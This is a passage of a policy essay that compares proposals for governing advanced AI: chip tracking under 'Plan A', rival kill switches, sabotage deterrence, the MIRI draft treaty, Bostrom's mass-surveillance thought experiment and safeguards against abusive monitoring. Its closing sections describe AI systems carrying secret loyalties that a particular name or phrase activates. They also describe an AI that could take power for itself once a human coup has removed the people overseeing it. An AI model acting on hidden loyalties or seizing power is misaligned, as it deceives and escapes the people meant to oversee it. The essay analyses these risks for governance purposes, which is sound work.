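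The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones. They would then move nearly all of them to licensed data centres, which each side could inspect in the other's territory. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, reports the scenario's estimate that 98.5% of chips would be located. The monitoring technology would take an estimated one or two years to prepare. According to 80,000 Hours, the scenario's estimate is that it would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre, which is close to Cankaya's target.

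Under Plan A, companies would keep training new models below a limit on capability, which both countries would raise at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they would pause once AIs roughly matched the best human experts, then use large numbers of these AIs to study alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Plan A forecasts that the economy would roughly double every year even during this "slowdown".

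Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others could check the results. Because there would be no global regulator, nobody could take control of one. Countries other than the United States and China would have little say, though. Alexander calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who would follow the rules in return for access to the AIs and a share of the wealth.

### Can openness prevent a monopoly?

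Kokotajlo fears that one company or government could gain enormous power by keeping the best AI to itself. Plan A would therefore require developers to publish how they train their models and what goes on in their research data centres, while keeping customers' conversations private. Companies in several countries could then catch up with the leaders, and outsiders could look for hidden biases or loyalties in a model. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* says that transparency could also let people learn which practices are dangerous and stop using them.

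This openness would also ease the transparency–security trade-off, since an inspector can't steal a method that its owner has already published. The MIRI draft, by contrast, would punish people for publishing many of the same methods. Plan A seems to handle the danger of monopoly better, because it gives other companies the means to compete with a leader that abuses its position. But it protects people from companies more than from governments. If the US and China agreed to lower the limit on capability, or to let only friendly companies approach it, other developers would have no recourse.

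Openness would mainly hurt the United States, whose companies have the most secrets to lose. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the terms China would like best, including access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. Beijing would see terms that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. In the online discussion *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one participant replies that a side that is falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so Washington might become interested if it expected China to catch up anyway. This is reasonable, but the deal would then depend on a forecast that the two governments may not share.

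### Chips that a rival can destroy

Kokotajlo expects the world's computing power to grow between tenfold and a hundredfold during the deal's long slowdown. If the deal then collapsed, the two countries would start racing again with far more chips than before. Plan A would therefore let each side destroy the chips the other had added since the deal began.

One method is a kill switch that the rival controls. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* mentions software that would eventually let either the United States or China stop the chips in licensed data centres at any time. Another method is to build new data centres in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia, where Chinese forces could easily reach the site, and China might build in Canada. Either side could then destroy the other's chips without attacking its territory, and ideally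 without killing anybody. 80,000 Hours calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

Disabling a data centre in Mongolia is much less likely to start a war than a missile strike on Texas. But the threat would become more drastic as countries came to depend on AI. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37, so a switch that stopped most of the country's AI would stop most of its economy. Such a switch would give far more power than the offline licences described earlier would give a regulator today. A government might hesitate to use it over anything less than a total breakdown, and a rival could count on that.

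The plan can also reverse only part of the progress, as Kokotajlo acknowledges. Destroying chips would not erase ten years of published research. If better methods made each chip 1.5 times as productive every year, a surviving chip could do nearly 58 times as much useful work after ten years as when the deal began.

### How far could a secret project get?

The AI Futures Project thinks a covert project in its scenario would have less than a 10% chance of winning. To win, the covert project would have to stay hidden and progress fast enough to overtake the open ones. If each had a 30% chance and the two were independent, the combined chance would be 9%.

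The estimate depends heavily on how many chips a cheating country can hide. The paper assumes that a covert Chinese project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s at the start of 2029, when the world has about 200 million and uses roughly half of them for AI research. The open projects therefore have about 200 times as much computing power for research. Alexander says the paper calculates that the hidden chips would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

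They also assume that the covert project learns little from everybody else's work. Publishing so much research makes that less plausible, which is one reason Plan A calls for most progress to come from adding chips instead of inventing better algorithms. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

A 10% chance of winning also doesn't imply a 90% chance of punishment, because a project can fail by being too slow, without anybody finding it. The cheat would then lose only the money it spent, which might seem a reasonable price for insurance against the deal's collapse. If every failed project did lead to punishment, then by the earlier formula for deterrence, cheating would be worthwhile only when the gain was more than nine times the loss.

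A reader of the group's blog objected that China could benefit even if its covert project failed, because the deal would slow American progress. It would, but China would get that benefit by signing, whether or not it cheated. China would lose the benefit if the United States discovered the hidden chips and abandoned the deal, so in Coe and Vaynman's terms it is part of the surplus that cheating puts at risk. The objection is more troubling if China expects to escape punishment or needs only a few years of delay.

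A reader in the online discussion of *AI 2040* raises a different objection, that controls on large data centres would leave researchers free to discover more efficient methods. Somebody might publish an algorithm that makes superintelligence possible on modest hardware. The reader wants the United States and China to restrict such knowledge to people with security clearances and to have officials work in each other's laboratories.

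Others replied that Plan A does include substantial efforts to slow algorithmic progress, and that about 90% of this progress depends on a lot of compute. One defender of the plan warned that restricting what researchers say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant objected to the alternative because, if both governments had the secret algorithm, each could run it without the other knowing.

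That reply seems right, but it applies to Plan A too. As Alexander writes, once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, no deal between governments that distrust each other can work, because anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers. Plan A therefore aims to finish within a decade or two. The MIRI draft aims to postpone that point indefinitely by restricting research, which requires its more intrusive rules.

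Hidden chips are also a bigger problem for a halt than for a slowdown, because the open projects would stand still during a halt, whereas under Plan A they keep advancing ahead of the cheat. 500,000 H100s running at half their theoretical speed could pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 34 minutes.

### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology entrepreneur Wang. They argue that if a state were close to building superintelligence, its rivals would try to sabotage the project for fear that the state might dominate them or lose control of the system. A government that expects sabotage would have much less reason to start such a project. They compare this to the Cold War's mutual assured destruction and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

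*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that states may end up in this position by default. It describes increasingly severe measures, from cyberattacks and poisoning models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. Its precedents include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These examples show that states do sabotage dangerous projects, but North Korea built its bombs anyway. Neither Iran nor North Korea could have retaliated on the scale that the United States or China could.

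MAIM can be stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it. But a bid for dominance has no obvious sign. A decisive training run may look much like the previous one in satellite images, and a breakthrough in algorithms may not physically change the data center at all.

Suppose a government believes there is a chance q that a rival's project would lead to dominance. Dominance would cost the government D, and an attack would cost it C, including the rival's retaliation. If the attack is certain to work, it seems worthwhile when

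q > C / D

With C = 20 and D = 100, the government would attack once it was more than 20% sure. If its estimates were accurate, up to four-fifths of the projects it attacked would never have led to dominance. Against a nuclear-armed rival, C might be 90, and the government would wait until it was 90% sure, which could be too late. If an attack would work only half the time, the government would need to be twice as sure. For the nuclear-armed rival, that would mean more than 100% sure, so no attack would be worthwhile, and the threat would not deter anyone who made the same calculation.

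Better security makes this problem worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that improved surveillance and stronger defences may make covert sabotage increasingly difficult. States would then be able to threaten only missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. The measures that keep thieves and foreign agents out of a laboratory would also remove the least violent way of stopping its work.

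*Against racing to AGI* nevertheless considers deterrence promising. It notes that MAIM's proponents treat missile attacks as a last resort, and that mutual threats would slow both sides rather than rush them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also recommend that governments build data centres far from cities, make them more transparent, and tell each other in advance how they would escalate. Scher and colleagues decided against requiring remote sites because they think governments could shut down most data centres without much collateral damage.

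These measures would reduce the danger, but each needs some cooperation. A government that let its rival see into its data centres would probably want the same access in return, and the two would then need rules about what inspectors could see. MAIM therefore works best when the rivals already have something like a verification agreement.

### Twenty thousand hidden chips

The table compares what would happen under each proposal if American intelligence found a warehouse with 20,000 undeclared H100s. The warehouse would draw about 28 MW. At half their theoretical speed, the chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours and 10^27 in about 1.6 years.

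| | MIRI draft | Plan A | MAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a breach? | Yes, at 1,250 times the limit for unmonitored chips | Yes, because the chips are outside licensed data centres | There is no rule to break |
| Who decides? | The United States and China together, though any member may act alone in an emergency | Each government judges the other | Each rival alone |
| On what evidence? | Chip registers, intelligence and a challenge inspection | Sales records, audits and intelligence | Its own intelligence |
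| Who acts? | The Council, then any member willing to use force | The host government, then the rival if the deal collapses | Any state able to sabotage the site |
| Who could stop the enforcer? | The Council, unless the enforcer has a veto | A rival able to retaliate | A rival able to retaliate |

Suppose first that the warehouse is in a medium-sized country. Under the MIRI draft, the accuser would not have to prove what the chips were for. The 1946 plan treated secret uranium mines the same way. The country would have five days to explain itself. If the Council then ordered an inspection immediately, inspectors could be inside on the sixth day. By then the chips could have completed about ten runs of 10^24 FLOP, and someone could have copied the models elsewhere. The United States and China could take the chips away but might never find the copies.

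If the warehouse is in China, Beijing could veto both the inspection and any penalty. Washington would be left with its own intelligence and the right to take Protective Actions, so it would be making the same threat as under MAIM. The treaty would still help, because it would already have defined 20,000 hidden chips as a violation, and American analysts could compare the evidence with China's register. But Washington would ultimately have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power, and the treaty could not make that any safer.

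Under Plan A, if a company had hidden the chips, Beijing would have a chance to deal with the matter itself. If the government had hidden them, the discovery would prove bad faith but not greatly change the balance, because 20,000 chips are only 4% of what Plan A assumes China could conceal. Destroying all of China's new data centres in response would be far out of proportion, and China would probably do the same to America's. A more believable penalty would be to switch off some of China's licensed chips, perhaps 40,000 for the 20,000 it had hidden, until inspectors had counted the rest. The two governments would have to agree on the scale of penalties in advance and build switches that could stop part of a site.

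Under MAIM, the United States might reasonably ignore the warehouse. Another 20,000 chips would hardly suggest a bid for dominance, since smugglers had already moved about 33 times as many into China by the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's central estimate. If American officials thought the site was part of something larger, they might hack it and say nothing. China might then not know who had attacked the site or what the attacker wanted it to stop doing.

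The evidence could also be wrong. If the warehouse in the medium-sized country held bitcoin miners, the MIRI draft would give that country's government the best chance to prove it, because the government could invite inspectors in before anyone acted. MAIM gives a suspected country no such right. But if the United States declared an emergency and bombed the warehouse on the first day, the MIRI draft's only remedy would be a review that needed the US vote.

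## Worldwide surveillance as a safeguard: Bostrom's proposal and its critics

MIRI's draft treaty would cover clusters as small as 17 chips, as well as individual researchers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has considered whether governments might one day need to watch everybody. His *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is about dangerous technology in general, argues in detail for such a system but stops short of recommending it. Cheaper AI training could push an AI agreement toward similarly broad surveillance.

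### The black ball

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. He considers it lucky that real bombs need kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

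Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features. Police cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns. States have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital security is at stake. And people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them too. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

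He describes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Bostrom's example | What goes wrong | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Preventive policing in every country |
| Safe first strike | A few powerful states have strong reasons to do something devastating | Global governance |
| Worse global warming | Huge numbers of people each do slight damage that adds up | Global governance and ordinary enforcement |
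| Surprising strangelets | A technology has a hidden flaw that causes a disaster even if everyone cooperates | Greater caution, which may not be enough |

A race to build superintelligence resembles Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to somebody more reckless. Watching individuals would do little to prevent this, and Bostrom thinks stronger domestic surveillance could just as easily make conflict between states worse. The case for watching everyone depends mainly on the "easy nukes" scenario, which would include an AI model that could guide any user through making a pandemic virus.

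Bostrom argues that milder measures would not be enough in that scenario. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die, and he suggests that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. If the number required is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning between three and six powers of ten, halving the supply of attackers makes a difference only when that number lies between the halved supply and the original one. That band is 0.3 of a power of ten wide (the base-10 logarithm of 2), which is 5–10% of the range.

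Reliable protection would therefore require states to be able to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack. It would also require an authority that could make every state do this, since an attacker might need only one refuge. Bostrom compares a country that refused on privacy grounds to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

### A camera around every neck

Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", his deliberately Orwellian name for a device worn around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the video and sound in real time and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or dispatch police or a drone. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Software and human supervisors monitor the officers.

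Bostrom calculates that the system would take less than 1% of world output if its cost fell to about $140 per person per year. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is an assumption about how far prices might fall, and nobody has worked out what a real tag would cost.

False alarms could be a bigger problem than money. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out mass destruction whatever the penalty. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If the software wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everybody else, it would flag eight million innocent people, a thousand for each dangerous one. He expects that after the loss of a few cities the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even that ratio would require a false-alarm rate no higher than 0.01%.

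Bostrom says little about the case against surveillance, which he considers well known, and gives no overall verdict. But he warns that the system could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority control every part of life. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, people might never again be free to try an alternative. Even a well-run system might inspire others to build copies without its safeguards.

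But Bostrom doubts that governments can safely wait for a black ball to appear. A surveillance system would take years to build, and a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. Governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it is risky even if nobody intends to use it fully.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, call Bostrom's paper the most dramatic sign yet of where an "uncritical embrace of security logics" may lead. "Uncritical" seems a little unfair to Bostrom, who lists so many dangers himself, though he examines one side of the argument in far more detail than the other. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. A reassuring trend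 would not rule out a single black ball, but it would weaken the case for acting now, because Bostrom says the force of his argument is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

### Why Caplan fears a world government more

In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan had already argued that world government might be the greater danger. He asks why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became milder after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors were unwilling to keep making the sacrifices that total control required. Caplan thinks the main reason was probably that senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can shut out foreign influence, but it then stagnates and may become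 weak enough for its neighbours to overthrow. Under a totalitarian world government, there would be no freer countries for officials to compare with their own, and no neighbours to overthrow it.

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that such a government will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. He puts the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall and at 25% if it falls to one. He admits that these are guesses. In a 2008 Econlib post, he wrote that anyone who feared for their own future after reading the chapter was taking him too seriously.

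Caplan doubts that better surveillance alone would make totalitarian rule last longer. He argues that jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep a country in fear, and that the real threat to these regimes came from senior officials who secretly had doubts. He worries more about technology that could expose private thoughts, such as brain scans. Software that analysed everything an official had said and written for twenty years might come closer to doing that than the cameras he had in mind.

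North Korea is an awkward case for Caplan's theory. Its system has survived the deaths of two leaders, even though it borders a much richer and freer South Korea. Caplan expected the neighbours of such a hermit state to overwhelm it in the long run, but nuclear weapons have made that far more dangerous. Outside rivals are probably a weaker check on a nuclear-armed dictatorship than he supposed.

Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people better than the present arrangement does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically and that the danger was what it might later become. Bostrom also suggested that one country could use a breakthrough in AI to subdue the rest. Caplan thought modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly for that, but it is hard to be sure, because a lead of a few months might matter a great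 deal.

When Caplan posted an early summary in Econlib (2005), one reader proposed a democratically planned world government restrained by a constitution. Another objected that governments already ignore their constitutions and would do so more readily if nobody could leave. The plan's supporter replied that despots usually need a foreign enemy to justify emergency powers, and a world government would have none. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* makes a similar objection to the second reader's, stressing that people could not "vote with their feet". Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, points out that anarchy has risks too. However, those risks are as much an argument for solving particular global problems as for a single government.

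An AI inspectorate would leave the number of countries unchanged, so Caplan's 25% estimate does not apply to it. But dissidents could still lose the option of escaping surveillance by fleeing abroad if the agreement made every member monitor individuals in the same way. Inspecting data centres would not remove that option.

### From 29,000 chips to four

Suppose a training run of 10^26 FLOP produces a dangerous capability today. A chip running at 40% of the speed assumed in earlier examples performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, so the run needs about 29,000 chips. They would draw about 40 MW, and inspectors would have a good chance of finding the site.

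If better algorithms cut the necessary compute threefold each year, then after five years the same capability would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which about 120 chips in 15 servers could supply. If they cut it sixfold each year, four chips would be enough.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. Their 95% confidence interval was five to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly fall of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used another method and found somewhat higher rates, so a sixfold yearly fall is a high but not unreasonable assumption.

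| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips needed after five years | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 1,500 | 2 MW |
| 3-fold | 120 | 170 kW |
| 5.3-fold | 7 | 10 kW |
| 6-fold | 4 | 6 kW |

A fixed limit on compute would miss a growing number of dangerous runs each year. Even MIRI's limit of 16 chips would be too high after about seven years at the threefold rate, or four at the sixfold rate. If governments lowered the limit to keep up, the agreement would soon cover universities, hospitals and small companies, and eventually some private homes. Each extension could look like a small adjustment to an existing rule. Inspectors could no longer detect runs from buildings and power lines, so they would have to ask who owned a few chips, what they ran on them and which algorithms they knew about.

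The trend may not continue, especially for small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the past gain it could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The transformer's advantage over the older design grows with the size of the run, so small models had improved much more slowly than the usual figures suggest. The easiest improvements may also come first, and some capabilities may need a model too large for the memory of four chips.

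These figures cover only training, though. If somebody steals or publishes a dangerous model's weights, other people can run it on a few chips without waiting five years for better algorithms. Protecting the weights could therefore do more to keep monitoring narrow than any forecast of training costs.

### Would the best systems still need large sites?

Better algorithms help large developers too. After five years at the threefold rate, the 29,000-chip site could do work that would take about seven million chips today. The most capable systems would therefore still come from large sites, and inspectors could concentrate on those.

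This is a good reply if the danger is that one country will dominate another, because the outcome then depends on who has the better system. It is less reassuring if the danger is a model that helps amateurs make a virus, because a better model elsewhere does not make that one harmless unless its owners have used it to develop defences such as faster vaccines. They would have some time to do so, since at the threefold rate it would take about seven years for a run that took 29,000 chips to need only 16.

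Governments could also monitor the materials an attacker would need next, such as DNA. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. He also suggests background checks for staff in some biology laboratories. He acknowledges that such measures cover only particular dangers and may not work for ever, but they would involve watching a few companies and laboratories instead of everyone with a computer, so they seem a much better place to start than the freedom tag. Cyberattacks are harder to control this way because they need no comparable material, though owners can repair the software that attackers exploit.

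### Surveillance with hardly any spies

Until recently, watching a whole population took many people, some of whom might disobey or leak information. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million inhabitants, roughly one for every 180, and a large network of informants. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the government, and the security forces held back. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk.

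AI could do most of this work with very few people. Suppose each person in a country of ten million speaks about 20,000 tokens a day. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token would need about 4 × 10^22 operations to read a day's transcripts. About 1,200 chips could do this, again at 40% of their full speed. At the Stasi's ratio of staff to population, the same country would need about 55,000 staff, who could have listened to only a fraction of the conversations.

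The government would still need microphones, engineers and police to make arrests, but only a few people would have to know what the software was looking for. A treaty that limited training would not forbid this, because the government would be running an already trained model on a fairly small cluster.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how AI could help a few people seize a state. Anyone who tried this in the past needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but capable AI could replace many of them. The paper identifies three main dangers: AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems. It recommends rules against using AI for coups, checks for secret loyalties, and shared access to powerful capabilities.

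A body that monitors AI would need similar protection, because it would probably use AI to analyse what it collected. Anyone who could secretly alter that software might make it overlook one country's violations or flag a president's critics as suspects. The inspectors might not notice, since they would see only the alerts the software sent.

In an online discussion of the coup research, a reader adds that people who use AI to seize power would have to trust it, and would have few humans left to control it. A human coup could therefore make it easier for the AI to take power for itself. This risk depends on the AI having aims of its own, which its users might not discover until it was too late.

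### Would the proposed limits work?

A narrow mandate is the simplest way to keep monitoring away from ordinary people. Inspectors who may enter only sites with more than 1,000 chips would have no right to search a newspaper office. But there would be pressure to lower that number as AI training came to need less compute, and MIRI's draft would let the director-general change limits immediately in an emergency. It would be safer to let officials tighten the rules for large sites but require every member to ratify any extension to small sites or individuals. Some dangerous small training runs would go undetected while members debated an extension. That drawback seems acceptable, because some governments' misuse of INTERPOL shows how easily a member can stretch even a clear mandate.

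Expiry dates force governments to defend a power again, although they may do so without telling the public how they use it. The American law that the NSA used to collect phone records had an expiry date, and Congress renewed it several times before Snowden's disclosures. Congress ended the bulk collection only in 2015, when the law was about to expire again and the public knew about the programme. An AI agreement should therefore require a public report on inspectors' activities before each renewal vote. It should also require inspectors to delete old data and remove equipment when a power lapses, since cameras left in place would make it easier to resume surveillance. However, a government planning to cheat could wait for a publicly known expiry date.

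In a split-key system, several parties must approve a search. Bostrom proposes something similar, in which independent groups must give permission and officials see only the information they need. Suppose three of five keyholders must agree, and each has a 10% chance of approving an abusive search. If they decide independently, the chance of abuse is about 0.9%. If three of them always vote together, it rises to 10%, the same as with a single keyholder. In most AI proposals the keyholders would be governments, which may have a common interest in finding dissidents. A court or a data-protection authority should therefore hold a key without which no search involving people can proceed. Even then, the keys protect only data inside the system, and a host government could still install its own cameras next to the official ones.

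Outside auditors can look for abuse that the keyholders approved or missed. Random checks are unlikely to find rare abuse. If 100 out of a million searches were improper, an auditor who checked 300 at random would have only a 3% chance of finding any of them, so auditors should look especially at searches that involve journalists or opposition politicians. They also need to hear from somebody who will argue against the authorities. A secret court approved the NSA's phone programme for years, usually after hearing only the government's side. Auditing the software would be harder, because a model with a secret loyalty might act on it only in response to a particular name or phrase. Testing the finished model could miss this, so auditors would need the training records too.

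A system that releases only a yes or no exposes little information to theft, which makes it the most promising of these limits for data centres. How well it protects people depends on the question, since a yes or no can reveal whether a site exceeded the training limit or whether a man criticised the president. Repeated questions can also reveal a lot, since 33 answers are enough to pick out one person among eight billion. An agreement would have to fix the permitted questions in advance and limit how often anyone could ask them. A data centre operator could dispute a wrong answer by rerunning the work in front of inspectors, but a person whom the software wrongly labelled dangerous would have no comparable way to dispute it and might never learn what had prompted the answer.
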